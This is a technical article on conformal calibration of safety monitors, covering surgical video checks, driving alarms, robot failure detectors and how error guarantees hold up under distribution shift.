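The test can only detect failures that show up in the input. A study of surgical videos found that errors were concentrated in a group that nobody can reliably identify while the system is running.

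### The surgical videos

When surgeons remove a gallbladder by keyhole surgery, the complication they fear most is an injury to the bile duct, which usually happens because they mistake one structure for another. Guidelines therefore ask them to establish the "critical view of safety" before they apply the first clip. The view has three criteria:

- the area around the ducts and vessels is clear of fat and fibrous tissue;
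- the lower third of the gallbladder is separated from the tissue that attaches it to the liver;
- two structures, and only two, enter the gallbladder.

Surgeons often believe they have a sufficient view when they don't, so an automatic second opinion could help. In *When accuracy hides risk*, Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026) studied a monitor that analyzes the video and either confirms that the view is sufficient or prompts the surgeon to keep checking. Confirming an insufficient view counts as a miss.

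Xiang and colleagues used 1,000 videos from 24 countries, each showing the 90 seconds before the first clip. Three experts from a pool of 20 rated each video. A video counts as sufficient if a majority judged each criterion met. The researchers call an insufficient video "disputed" if one of the three experts judged all the criteria met, and "clear" if none did. Of the 495 insufficient videos in the training set, 135 were disputed.

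The study compared two ways of choosing the monitor's threshold. Standard conformal calibration keeps false confirmations at or below 10% of insufficient videos on average. The "certified" rule applies the 10% limit separately to all insufficient videos, to disputed ones, to several equipment vendors and countries, and to premature confirmations (those made before the view is visible). It uses Learn-then-Test, which tests candidate thresholds on calibration data, to choose the most permissive threshold that meets all these limits with 90% confidence. The researchers fixed the models, thresholds and analysis plan before downloading the labels of the 300 test videos.

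| Test videos | Standard calibration | Certified rule |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient, falsely confirmed | 25 of 238 | 7 of 238 |
| Disputed, falsely confirmed | 8 of 39 | 2 of 39 |
| Clear, falsely confirmed | 17 of 199 | 5 of 199 |
| Sufficient, confirmed too early | 7 of 62 | 2 of 62 |
| Sufficient, confirmed on time | 35% | 10% |

Standard calibration had an overall false-confirmation rate of 10.5%, close to its 10% limit, but it falsely confirmed 21% of disputed videos. In five of the eight disputed videos it falsely confirmed, the experts had not agreed that only two structures entered the gallbladder, the criterion most directly tied to cutting the wrong structure. The small calibration set does not explain the higher rate in disputed videos. On the training videos, a threshold that kept the overall rate below 10% with high confidence still falsely confirmed about 18% of disputed videos.

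Xiang and colleagues prove that this pattern should be expected. They assume that each video has a fixed number of experts in the pool who would approve it, and that the panel is three experts drawn at random. If 8 of 20 experts would approve a video, the panel finds it insufficient about 66% of the time, and in 71% of those cases one member dissents, which makes the video disputed. If only 2 of 20 would approve it, the panel almost always finds it insufficient, and one member dissents 27% of the time.

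Suppose a recogniser can predict exactly how many experts would approve each video. To confirm as many sufficient videos as possible at a fixed overall rate of false confirmations, it should confirm the videos with the most approval. But the insufficient videos with the most approval are also the most likely to be disputed. The theorem is that, of all rules with the same overall rate of false confirmations, the one that confirms the largest number of sufficient videos also falsely confirms the largest number of disputed ones.

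A second theorem extends this to imperfect recognisers and shows that the error rate on disputed videos rises or stays the same as a recogniser's noise decreases. Suppose 27% of insufficient videos are disputed and the overall error rate stays at 10%. If a better recogniser cuts the error rate on clear videos from 6% to 3%, the threshold can be looser, and the error rate on disputed videos rises from 21% to 29%.

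The evidence for this second claim is weaker. Among 11 recognisers tested on the training videos, the more accurate ones tended to confirm more disputed videos, but the confidence interval for the correlation included zero. On the test videos, the less accurate of two recognisers confirmed 12 disputed videos and the more accurate one confirmed 8. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only compares recognisers when one is a noisier version of the other.

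The panel assumption is also an idealisation. An automated system assigned the experts, but the dataset's documentation doesn't describe the assignment as random, and the official labels use a majority on each criterion instead of counting experts who approved all three. The perfect recogniser's error rate on disputed videos would be between 17% and 31% under any distribution of opinion in the pool that reproduces the observed votes.

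It's also debatable whether confirming a disputed video is always a mistake. Xiang and colleagues estimate that a majority of the whole pool would reject 56% of the disputed videos that standard calibration confirms for a recogniser about as accurate as theirs, and 23% for a perfect recogniser. They consider both rates unacceptable for a safety check. But most experts would approve most of the videos counted as errors for the perfect recogniser, so it seems wrong to call the better recogniser less safe.

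Calibrating each group separately requires knowing which group a new case belongs to. During an operation, nobody knows whether three experts would disagree, and a network trained to predict disagreement performed poorly. The certified rule avoids this problem because it uses expert disagreement only for calibration, and then applies one strict threshold to every video.

On-time confirmations fell from 35% to 10% because clear and sufficient videos also have to meet the strict threshold. On the training videos, the limit for disputed videos accounted for the entire drop. A less demanding option is to compute an ordinary conformal threshold for each group and use the strictest. On the test videos, this also confirmed 2 of 39 disputed videos, and confirmed 18% of sufficient ones on time. But this method limits errors only on average over calibration sets. When Xiang and colleagues repeatedly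 resampled the calibration data, it exceeded at least one limit 32% of the time, compared with 1.6% for the certified rule.

The test included only 39 disputed videos, so its results are compatible with a true error rate of up to 15% under the certified rule. The rule's formal guarantee doesn't strictly apply to this test, partly because disputed videos made up 27% of insufficient videos in training but only 16% in the test. Only 8 of the 15 videos the rule confirmed were actually sufficient, because insufficient videos were far more common. No surgeon has used the system, and the study did not measure injuries.

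A 10% limit is lax for a check before clipping, as Xiang and colleagues acknowledge, but a stricter one would take more disputed videos to certify. Certifying a limit of α with 90% confidence requires n calibration cases in a group, where (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ 0.1. Even if the monitor makes no errors on those cases, that means at least 22 for a 10% limit, 45 for 5% and 230 for 1%. The training set's 135 disputed videos are too few for a 1% limit, and datasets that publish only the majority label can't support any limit for disputed cases.

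## How to set alarms with a guaranteed error rate

An obvious way for a monitor to use prediction sets is to act when the set contains one label and defer otherwise. A car that follows this rule with 90% coverage may be wrong more than 10% of the time when it acts, because coverage is an average over all frames, and the errors may be concentrated in the single-label frames where the car acts.

When the car acts on a wrong label, the set has left out the true one. Such frames therefore make up at most a share α of all frames. Dividing by the share on which the car acts gives

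P(error | one label) ≤ α / P(one label)

If α is 0.1 and 40% of prediction sets have one label, the bound on the error rate among those sets is 0.1 / 0.4 = 25%. In 1,000 frames, all 100 permitted errors could fall among the 400 on which the car acts. If the car acts on fewer than 10% of frames, the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative.

Lowering α makes the sets larger, so fewer of them have one label. To reduce the bound to 1% while still acting on 40% of frames, α would have to be 0.4%. That requires at least 249 calibration frames and a model that can still give a single label for 40% of frames.

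The rule gives no useful bound on the miss rate either. Suppose the classifier mislabels 5% of frames and every prediction set contains only the classifier's first choice. Coverage is then 95%, above the 90% target, but the monitor never defers, so it misses every error.

### Two thresholds from one list

It is better to calibrate the alarm directly. This works with any heuristic score, such as a distance from the training data. In an invented example, the score runs from 0 to 100, a high score means danger, and engineers have labelled 19 unsafe and 19 safe frames:

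Unsafe: 22, **31**, 38, 44, 49, 53, 58, 65, 68, 71, 73, 76, 79, 82, 85, 88, 91, 94, 97

Safe: 3, 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 17, 20, 23, 26, 29, 33, 36, 41, 46, 51, 55, **62**, 75

To keep the miss rate at or below ε, the threshold is set to the k-th lowest of the m unsafe scores, where k is (m + 1)ε rounded down. For a limit of 10%, k is 2 and the threshold is 31, so the monitor raises an alarm at scores of 31 or above. By the rank argument, a new unsafe frame has a 2 in 20 chance of scoring lower. The threshold does not depend on the safe frames, and 8 of the 19 safe frames, or 42%, would trigger an alarm.

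To limit false alarms instead, the engineers apply the ordinary conformal procedure to the safe scores. The 18th lowest is 62, so the monitor raises an alarm for any score above 62, and a new safe frame has a 2 in 20 chance of triggering one. But 7 of the 19 unsafe frames score 62 or less, so the monitor would miss 37% of them.

Either monitor could be described as "conformally calibrated at 90%", although only the first limits the dangerous error. A team can also use both thresholds, so that the car drives on below 31, brakes above 62, and slows down or hands over control in between. On average over calibration sets, at most 10% of unsafe frames would then pass as safe and at most 10% of safe frames would cause braking. The drawback is that 13 of the 38 frames fall in the middle zone.

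Engineers can also compute the conformal p-values described earlier for an out-of-distribution score by ranking each new frame's score among those of familiar calibration frames. If the safe frames above are the familiar ones, a score of 58 has a p-value of 3/20 = 0.15 and a score of 80 has a p-value of 0.05. Raising an alarm whenever the p-value is at most α keeps the false alarm rate on familiar frames at or below α. The p-values put different scores, such as energy and Mahalanobis distance, on one scale, and they include the finite-sample correction that the common 95% rule lacks. Neither method limits the rate of misses.

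### What a limit on misses costs

Luo and colleagues' driver-warning system has to act before anyone knows how a situation will end, so it uses a program called Trajectron++ to forecast where nearby cars will go, and uses that forecast to compute the distance to them. They calibrate the system on recorded situations that did become unsafe, each with the score computed from its forecast.

To keep the miss rate at or below ε, the method needs at least 1/ε − 1 unsafe examples, or 19 when ε is 5%. Luo and colleagues prove that any warning rule that uses only the ranking of T unsafe scores has a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (T + 1)ε. With nine examples and a 5% limit, such a rule would warn in at least half of all safe situations. Luo and colleagues suggest using about 1.5/ε examples in practice, or roughly 30 for a 5% limit.

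They contrast this with a standard guarantee that holds with confidence 1 − δ for the calibration set actually used. Their formula requires log(1/δ) / (2ε²) examples, or about 600 for a 5% limit at 95% confidence. The comparison exaggerates the saving, because the formula is crude when errors are rare. If the threshold is the lowest unsafe score, the exact binomial calculation requires only 59 examples, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. With this rule, using 59 examples instead of 19 also reduces the chance that the deployed monitor's true miss rate is above 5%, from 38% (0.95¹⁹) to just under 5%.

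On nuScenes, a set of 952 short driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, the researchers calibrated the alarm with 50 to 70 unsafe examples and averaged the results over 100 random splits. The miss rate stayed within the proven bound, and the false-alarm rate was generally well below 1%. Results were similar on a second driving dataset.

Robot grasping was harder. The score was a network's estimate of the probability that a gripper would pick up an object and carry it. With a miss limit of 5%, the system raised false alarms on 11% of successful grasps, and with a limit of 10%, it did so on 4%. When Luo and colleagues replaced the score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the limit, but the system raised alarms on 90% to 95% of successful grasps. This is expected, because a random score that lets 5% of failures through without an alarm also lets only 5% of successes through.

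The researchers also argue that users need not worry much about clustered misses, because the miss rate varied little between splits. At a 6% limit, its variance was 0.0014, a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, so a split with a 10% miss rate would not be unusual. Chance alone could easily produce this much variation with about 50 unsafe examples. The test would also reveal little about clusters within one drive, since the researchers drew a single trajectory from each scene.

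The method's bound does not depend on how common unsafe situations are. Only unsafe examples set the threshold, so a team can deliberately collect more of them, provided they resemble the unsafe situations the car will meet. Recalibrating after deployment is harder because the method defines a situation as unsafe if it would become dangerous without a warning. Once drivers brake in response to warnings, nobody can see what would have happened without them.

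*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* also limits missed alarms. In its simulations, the pilot of an aircraft whose exact properties are uncertain pushes the rudder fully one way for a second, then the other way. A run is unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the alarm must come 0.25 seconds before that. The monitor forecasts the aircraft's state from its last three readings, then compares the forecast's distances to the nearest unsafe and nearest safe examples. To set the threshold, the researchers score each of the 50 unsafe runs against the other 49, so the same runs serve as both reference points and calibration data.

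The pilot sees a p-value and aborts when it exceeds the chosen miss rate. The p-value is roughly the share of unsafe calibration runs that looked no more dangerous than the current moment. A reading of 0.4 therefore does not mean a 40% risk of a dangerous manoeuvre, though a pilot could easily read it that way.

The paper shows the false-alarm rate only as a curve. The monitor raised fewer false alarms than three of the four alternatives. The fourth did better than the monitor by using the forecast sideways acceleration, the quantity that defines danger in this test. The nearest-neighbour score is meant for cases where nobody can define danger so directly. The results also look better because the lead time is only 0.25 seconds, about as long as a person takes to react to a simple signal. A useful warning would need a longer forecast, which would be less accurate and would probably cause more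 false alarms.

### From one frame to a whole run

A guarantee for one decision says little about a system that makes many. Suppose a monitor misses at most 1% of hazards at each step, and a run has 100 steps with a new hazard at each. The union bound states that the probability of at least one miss is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities:

P(at least one miss) ≤ 100 × 1% = 100%

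If a per-step guarantee allows misses on 1% of steps, the share of 100-step runs that contain a miss can be anywhere from 1% to 100%. It is 1% if all the misses fall in the same few runs, 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) if misses are independent, and 100% if each run contains exactly one. False alarms accumulate in the same way. At 30 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame means an average of 18 false alarms a minute.

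Engineers could tighten the limit to 0.01% per step, which would bring the union bound back to 1%. But they would need at least 9,999 unsafe calibration cases, and the monitor would be too cautious whenever misses tend to occur together.

The usual solution is to calibrate on whole runs, as the radiotherapy study calibrated on whole patients. To limit false alarms, the method takes the highest danger score from each successful calibration run. With 19 such runs and a 10% limit, the threshold is the 18th lowest of these scores. A new successful run then has at most a 10% chance of triggering an alarm at any point. The frames within a run can depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are exchangeable.

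One fixed threshold is wasteful if the score normally rises at certain moments, such as when a robot closes its gripper. Engineers can instead use some successful runs to estimate the typical score μ(t) and its spread σ(t) at each time t. For each of the remaining successful runs, they compute

M = max over t of (s(t) − μ(t)) / σ(t)

where s(t) is the run's score at time t. The ordinary conformal procedure gives a threshold q for M, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever s(t) exceeds μ(t) + q·σ(t). The threshold is then higher at moments when successful runs normally score high or vary a lot.

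For misses, each unsafe run's number is the highest score it reached while there was still time to act, since one early alarm is enough. A long run therefore gives the monitor more chances both to catch a failure and to raise a false alarm.

Monitors that check rules about a sequence of events need the same care. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, write such rules for robots, for example that a gripper must not drop an object before reaching the deposit box. They define each concept by reference images and use conformal methods to set how close the features of the current image must be to count as a match. In one example, the rule is that an object stays ungrasped, and a distance of more than 0.409 does not count as a match. The distances over four steps are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the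 last step breaks the rule. Because a rule combines many comparisons, limiting the error of each comparison does not limit the error of the rule. To get a guarantee for the whole rule, a team has to calibrate on complete runs.

### Learned failure scores for robots

Several recent robot monitors calibrate on whole runs. The robots follow learned policies. Some of these policies are vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models often fail, especially on new tasks. The monitors below set their thresholds using only successful runs, so their guarantees limit false alarms but not missed failures.

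*SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on successful and failed runs of many tasks to predict failure from the features in the policy's last layer. The network takes less than a millisecond per step. AUROC measures how well its scores separate failed from successful runs. In simulation, the simpler of two versions had an average AUROC of 0.814 on tasks seen in training and 0.780 on unseen tasks, while the Mahalanobis score fell from 0.803 to 0.675. On a real robot arm, however, the same version of SAFE fell from 0.868 to 0.642.

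The false-alarm bound did not hold reliably on unseen tasks. In a check with one random split of the tasks, false alarms were close to the chosen limit on two of five benchmarks and exceeded it on the other three. The researchers had calibrated on familiar tasks, so runs of new tasks were not exchangeable with the calibration runs. The guarantee isn't strict on familiar tasks either, because they also used the calibration runs to choose the detector's settings.

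*SAFE* describes an alarm as a declaration of failure "with nominal confidence 1 − α", which is easy to misread as the probability that the alarm is correct. Suppose a robot succeeds in 850 of 1,000 runs, and its monitor has a false-alarm rate of 15% and catches 80% of failures. The monitor raises about 128 false alarms and 120 correct ones, so slightly fewer than half of its alarms are correct.

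*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor that needs no examples of failure. It raises an alarm only if both recent camera images look unfamiliar and the policy's sampled actions are unusually scattered. The paper proves that a successful run under familiar conditions triggers an alarm with at most a chosen probability. Requiring both signals preserves this bound because it can only reduce the number of alarms.

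FIPER's headline results use a different threshold, computed separately for each time step, that the proof does not cover. With this threshold, the monitor caught 92% of failures but raised false alarms on 35% of successful runs, compared with 72% and 16% for the guaranteed whole-run band. The average of accuracy on failures and accuracy on successes was 78% for both methods. The per-step threshold gave earlier warnings, on average after 30% of the maximum run length instead of 47%, which may justify the extra false alarms if a failure could injure someone.

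Even 16% is far above the limits Römer and colleagues set, which ranged from 1% to 10%. This is probably mainly because they deliberately changed the conditions in about 70% of the test runs, for example by resizing the blocks the robot had to sort. They also trained the detector of unfamiliar images on the calibration runs, although they acknowledge that the proof requires separate ones. For the two real-robot tasks, they had only ten successful runs. A new run has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring higher than all ten, so no finite threshold based on their ranking can guarantee a false-alarm rate below 9.1%.

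*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) improves the learned score. A failed run usually contains many normal movements before anything goes wrong, and SAFE's training labels all of them as failure. Hide-and-Seek instead trains its detector to score the most suspicious moment of a failed run higher than that of a successful one. In a simulation with the π0 policy, its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on failed and successful runs) was 0.885 on familiar tasks and 0.892 on unseen ones, compared with 0.870 and 0.801 for SAFE. In a harder simulation with a newer policy, Hide-and-Seek's balanced accuracy fell from 0.856 on familiar tasks to 0.713 on unseen ones, and SAFE's fell from 0.788 to 0.641.

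These figures are averages over false-alarm limits of 15%, 20% and 25%, which are lax for a robot that stops at every alarm. Balanced accuracy combines misses and false alarms, but it is sometimes enough to tell whether the limit held. On unseen kitchen tasks with a real robot, Hide-and-Seek reached 0.972. Even if it caught every failure, it must have classified at least 94.4% of successful runs correctly, so false alarms averaged at most 5.6%, well within the limits. The 0.713 in the harder simulation is compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from 0% to 57%.

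Run length can also mislead evaluations of such monitors. Some simulators stop when the robot succeeds, so failed runs last longer, and a monitor that only counted seconds would separate failed runs from successful ones perfectly. *SAFE* avoids this by comparing all runs of a task at the time step where the shortest one ends. Römer and colleagues found that adding up scores over a whole run detects failures mostly because failed runs are longer, and so detects them late.

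### Limiting other kinds of loss

Risk control extends calibration from yes-or-no errors, like misses, to other losses that teams may want to limit, such as the share of pedestrians a detector overlooks or the error rate among the cases a system accepts. The table compares four methods, where 1 − δ is the confidence level and α is the limit on the average loss.

| Method | Loss | Guarantee | Algorithm |
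|---|---|---|---|
| Selective classification with guaranteed risk (2017) | Error rate among accepted cases | Holds with confidence 1 − δ for the calibration set used | Search for a threshold, computing an exact binomial upper bound on the error rate at each one tried |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets (2021) | Any bounded loss that never rises as sets grow | Holds with confidence 1 − δ for the calibration set used | Start with the largest sets and shrink them while an upper bound on the loss stays below α |
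| Learn-then-Test (2021) | Any bounded loss, or several at once | Holds with confidence 1 − δ for the calibration set used | Test every candidate threshold and keep those that pass after a correction for multiple tests |
| Conformal risk control (2022) | Any bounded loss that never rises with more caution | Holds on average over calibration sets | Take the least cautious threshold whose slightly inflated average loss is at most α |

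Selective classification guarantees a chosen error rate on accepted frames, which the single-label rule only seems to do. Suppose a threshold on the softmax score accepts 400 of 1,000 calibration frames, and the classifier is wrong on four of them. If the threshold was fixed in advance, the binomial upper bound on the error rate is 2.3% with 95% confidence. But the algorithm searches for the threshold by repeated halving, which takes about ten steps for 1,000 frames. Each step gets a tenth of the permitted 5% chance of failure, which raises the bound to 3.1%. Coverage alone gave a bound of 25% for the same share of accepted frames.

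Risk-controlling prediction sets need no correction for testing many thresholds. The loss can only rise as the sets shrink, so the procedure fails only if the upper bound fails at the one point where the true loss crosses α. Learn-then-Test doesn't require the loss to move in one direction. For each candidate threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the true loss exceeds α, and it keeps the thresholds where it rejects this hypothesis. To keep the overall chance of error within δ, a team can divide δ by the number of candidates, or test them in a fixed order and stop at the first that fails. The certified rule for surgical videos used this method because it had to meet several limits at once.

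Conformal risk control has the simplest formula. If the loss on calibration case i at threshold λ is L_i(λ) and can never exceed B, it chooses the least cautious λ for which

(L_1(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added B allows for the worst possible loss on the new case. For misses, B is 1 and the cases are the 19 unsafe frames listed earlier. A limit of 10% permits one miss, because (1 + 1)/20 = 0.1, so the threshold is 31 again. At 90% confidence, Learn-then-Test would certify only a threshold that always raises an alarm on this list. If the true miss rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no misses in 19 frames would be 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%, which is more than the 10% allowed at that confidence level.

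The formula also works for partial losses. Suppose the loss is the share of pedestrians missed in a frame, there are 99 calibration frames with pedestrians, and the limit is 5%. The losses on the calibration frames can add up to at most 4. A detector could still meet the guarantee if it missed every pedestrian in one frame out of 20, as long as it found everyone in the others.

The choice of loss also affects whether a guarantee still holds when unsafe cases become more common. Consider a monitor with a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 42%. If 1% of frames are unsafe, about 0.2% of the frames it accepts are unsafe. If 20% of frames are unsafe, that figure rises to about 4%, even though the miss and false-alarm rates stay the same. A limit on errors among accepted cases therefore holds only while the mix of cases stays the same, whereas a limit on the miss rate can still hold when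 the mix changes. Other changes can break both limits, even if the threshold adapts during operation.

### Uncertainty wrappers

Researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IESE introduced uncertainty wrappers in 2019. A wrapper attaches an error bound to each of a model's answers without changing the model or producing a set of possible answers. A decision tree sorts inputs by conditions that people can understand, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens. Engineers then count the model's errors in each branch on separate calibration data and compute a binomial upper bound on that branch's error rate.

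For example, if a branch for clear days has no errors in 500 frames, the upper bound on its error rate is 0.6% at 95% confidence. If a branch for rainy nights has six errors in 200 frames, the bound is 5.8%. A car with a 2% limit would therefore act on clear days and defer on rainy nights.

Unlike a conformal method, a wrapper keeps the model's single answer and lets the stated error rate vary. This suits a system that needs one answer and must decide whether to trust it. If every branch the car accepts has a valid bound below 2%, the error rate over all accepted frames is also below 2%. But with 20 branches at 95% confidence each, we should expect one invalid bound in the worst case, so a claim about all 20 needs higher confidence in each bound and more data.

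As with separate calibration for each group, more branches give more specific bounds but leave fewer calibration cases in each branch. A wrapper gives an easy frame and a hard one from the same rainy night the same bound unless the tree splits on a feature that separates them.

### How good the score has to be

All these methods put a bound on a heuristic score, and the quality of the score determines what the bound costs. A simple model gives a sense of the scale. If the scores of safe and unsafe cases follow two bell curves of equal width, the false-alarm rate at a miss rate of ε is

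false-alarm rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) − √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The table gives the results for two miss rates.

| AUROC of the score | False alarms at 10% misses | False alarms at 5% misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (random) | 90% | 95% |
| 0.64 | 78% | 87% |
| 0.78 | 58% | 71% |
| 0.87 | 38% | 52% |
| 0.95 | 15% | 25% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 5% |

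The first row matches what Luo and colleagues measured with random scores. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.78, SAFE's average on unseen simulated tasks, would raise false alarms on 71% of successful runs if it could miss only 5% of failures. Calibrating on successful runs instead would, in this model, give false alarms on 5% of successful runs and miss 71% of failures. Real scores don't follow bell curves exactly, but a score with a respectable benchmark AUROC can still be too weak to meet a strict limit on misses without frequent false alarms.

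More calibration data reduces the safety margin but cannot remove the trade-off between misses and false alarms. Luo and colleagues point out that even with unlimited data, the overlap between safe and unsafe scores determines which combinations of the two errors are possible. Engineers can use calibration to choose one of these combinations, but to reduce both errors they need a more informative score, which may require a better forecast, another sensor or more examples of failure to train on.

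## What happens to the guarantee when conditions change

All the guarantees described so far require new cases to be exchangeable with the calibration cases. The rank proof therefore fails for the camera if its 19 calibration frames come from a dry summer and the car now drives through snow. If 30% of snowy frames give the true label a score above 0.72, coverage in snow is 70%, and calibrating on more summer frames would not help.

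*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) measured a loss of coverage on 1,503 recordings of the noise that wing sections make in an airflow. Intervals with a 90% target covered 90.2% of ordinary test cases. When the researchers resampled the test cases to make certain frequencies and flow conditions more common, coverage fell to 82.2%.

A shift can also raise coverage, for example if the data become less noisy. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) point out in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* that without further assumptions, nobody can tell in advance whether coverage will rise or fall.

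### How far coverage can fall

The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event:

d(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same cases. "The prediction set contains the true answer" is one such event, so its probability can change by at most this distance. If P describes the calibration data and Q the data in operation, then

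coverage in operation ≥ 1 − α − d(P, Q)

Suppose all the calibration frames are dry, and 8% of the frames in operation are snowy while the rest resemble the calibration frames. The distance is at most 0.08, so coverage is at least 82%, even if every set is wrong in snow. If the whole drive is in snow, the distance is close to 1 and the bound is useless.

The loss adds to the error level, so it matters most when that level is low. At an α of 0.1%, a distance of 1% allows an error rate of up to 1.1%, eleven times the target.

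Barber and colleagues prove a related, often much tighter bound that compares only the scores. New paint on the road may change every image, but if the classifier ignores it, the scores and the coverage stay the same. But engineers can rarely know the distance in advance, because it depends on conditions the system has not yet encountered. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* calls estimating it impractical without the probability densities of both distributions. A team with plenty of labelled data from operation could estimate the distance between the scores, but it could also just recalibrate on those data.

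### Reweighting the calibration cases

Tibshirani and colleagues repair the guarantee for covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and answers does not. A car that moves from day to night work is an example, if a given image still calls for the same label. Under covariate shift, the n + 1 scores no longer have the same chance of being the new one, but their chances are proportional to a known weight:

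w(x) = probability of x in operation / probability of x in calibration

The method attaches these weights to the calibration scores and assigns the new case's weight to a score of infinity. The threshold is the lowest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α of the total.

Suppose night frames make up 20% of the calibration source but 60% of operation. A night frame then has a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and a day frame 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Four of the 19 calibration frames were taken at night, with scores of 0.33, 0.55, 0.72 and 0.91, and the total weight of the 19 is 19.5. A new day frame raises the total to 20, and scores up to the threshold must account for 18 of that. Those up to 0.72 account for only 16.5, so the threshold rises to 0.91. A new night frame raises the total to 22.5, of which 20.25 is required. That is more than the 19.5 from all the calibration frames, so the set has to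 include every label.

The sets grow because a few frames now have most of the total weight. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is 9.6 here, so the 19 frames provide about as much information as 10 equally weighted ones.

On the wing data, the true weights brought coverage back to 90.8%. In practice, engineers have to estimate the weights. They can train a classifier to tell calibration inputs from operating inputs and use p/(1 − p) as the weight, where p is the classifier's probability that an input comes from operation. This takes many inputs from operation, but they don't need labels. With estimated weights, coverage was 91.0%. Coverage varied more between random splits than it does with ordinary conformal prediction without a shift, mostly because weighting reduces the effective sample size, and the intervals were longer.

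But each wing recording has only five input values. Estimating the ratio for images with a million pixels is much harder, unless one simple variable, such as the time of day, accounts for the whole shift. The method also fails for conditions that calibration never included. If no calibration frame shows snow, the weight for snow is infinite, and reweighting the existing scores cannot replace the missing ones.

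Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that a similar method handles label shift, in which the mix of labels changes but the inputs with each label look the same as before. For example, a car may meet more pedestrians near a school. The method's weights depend on the label instead of the input.

### Favouring recent cases

If conditions drift over time, the newest cases probably resemble the next one most. Barber and colleagues therefore set each case's weight in advance according to its age. The latest case gets a weight of 0.99, the one before it 0.99², and so on. Users don't have to know what the shift looks like, only that recent cases are more relevant. If the data turn out to be exchangeable, the full guarantee still holds, which is not true of weights based on estimated likelihood ratios.

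For independent cases, the loss of coverage is at most twice the weighted average of the distances between the distributions of the past cases and that of the new one. If each past case has 0.99 times the weight of the next, and the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 per step, the loss is at most 2 × 0.0001 / (1 − 0.99) = 2 percentage points. With the same weights, the loss after a single sudden change k steps ago is at most 0.99ᵏ, which is 37 points after 100 steps and 5 points after 300.

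Barber and colleagues tested the method on two simulations and on two and a half years of electricity transfers between two Australian states. The table gives coverage, with a 90% target, and mean interval width.

| Data | Ordinary conformal | Recent cases weighted | Model also refitted with more weight on recent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 85.2%, width 0.57 | 89.0%, width 0.61 | 89.3%, width 0.53 |
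| Sudden changes (simulated) | 83.5%, width 5.99 | 88.4%, width 6.83 | 90.6%, width 4.13 |
| Gradual drift (simulated) | 83.8%, width 3.73 | 88.8%, width 4.29 | 90.7%, width 3.45 |

Weighting the scores without updating the model recovered most of the coverage but made the intervals 7% to 15% wider. Updating the model as well made the intervals narrower than the original ones, since a better model makes smaller errors.

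The method has two drawbacks for safety monitoring. It needs the true answer soon after each prediction. A power grid records this automatically, but a car's camera does not. The method also limits how strict the error level can be. With a factor of 0.99, the weights of all past cases never add up to more than 99, so the new case, which has a weight of 1, always has at least 1% of the total. At any error level below 1%, the set must include every possible answer. Stricter levels require a factor closer to 1, which makes the method adapt more slowly.

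### Allowing for a stated amount of shift

Engineers can also choose how much shift to tolerate and enlarge every set accordingly. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes the shift by two numbers: a share ρ of cases whose scores may change arbitrarily, and a margin m by which all other scores may move. Apart from a small finite-sample correction, the robust threshold is

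threshold = (1 − α + ρ) quantile of the calibration scores + m

With m set to zero, this protects against any shift with a total variation distance of up to ρ.

With α = 10%, ρ = 5% and m = 0.05, the quantile for the 19 camera frames moves from the 18th score to the 19th, which is 0.91, and the margin raises the threshold to 0.96. The set for the blurred figure at dusk grows from {pedestrian, cyclist} to all four labels. If ρ is as large as α, no finite threshold is high enough, and every set must contain every label. A robust method with 99% coverage can therefore tolerate arbitrary changes only if they affect less than 1% of cases.

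### Classes that calibration never included

A deer on the road has no correct label among pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle and clear road, so every prediction set for it is wrong. If 3% of frames show animals and coverage on the rest is 90%, overall coverage is 0.97 × 90% = 87.3%. A robust threshold with a ρ of 3% would raise coverage on familiar frames to 93% and bring overall coverage back above 90%, but every set for an animal would still be wrong.

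Ngnie's *CP-POL + PPI* combines ordinary prediction sets over the known labels with a calibrated test for novelty. It proves that no novelty test based on features alone can work without assumptions about how new classes differ from known ones. The earlier example of cats and dogs shows why, since no test can separate two classes whose features are the same.

A monitor that raises an alarm when the prediction set is empty would catch some new classes, but it would miss a deer that the network confidently labels as a cyclist, because the set would be {cyclist}.

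### When the car changes how people behave

A self-driving car can cause a distribution shift through its own driving. Pedestrians react differently to a car that approaches fast than to one that slows down, so calibration data from the old driving policy may be wrong for the new one. Recalibrating creates a circular problem, because the new data change the safety margin, which changes the policy, which changes the pedestrians' behaviour again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) handles this by changing the policy in small steps, with a margin for each step.

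In each round, the car drives many times with its current policy, and ordinary conformal calibration gives a radius q around the predicted path that contains the pedestrian's true path with 90% probability. The radius for the next policy must also allow for the pedestrian's reaction to the change:

next radius ≥ q + κ · |next radius − current radius|

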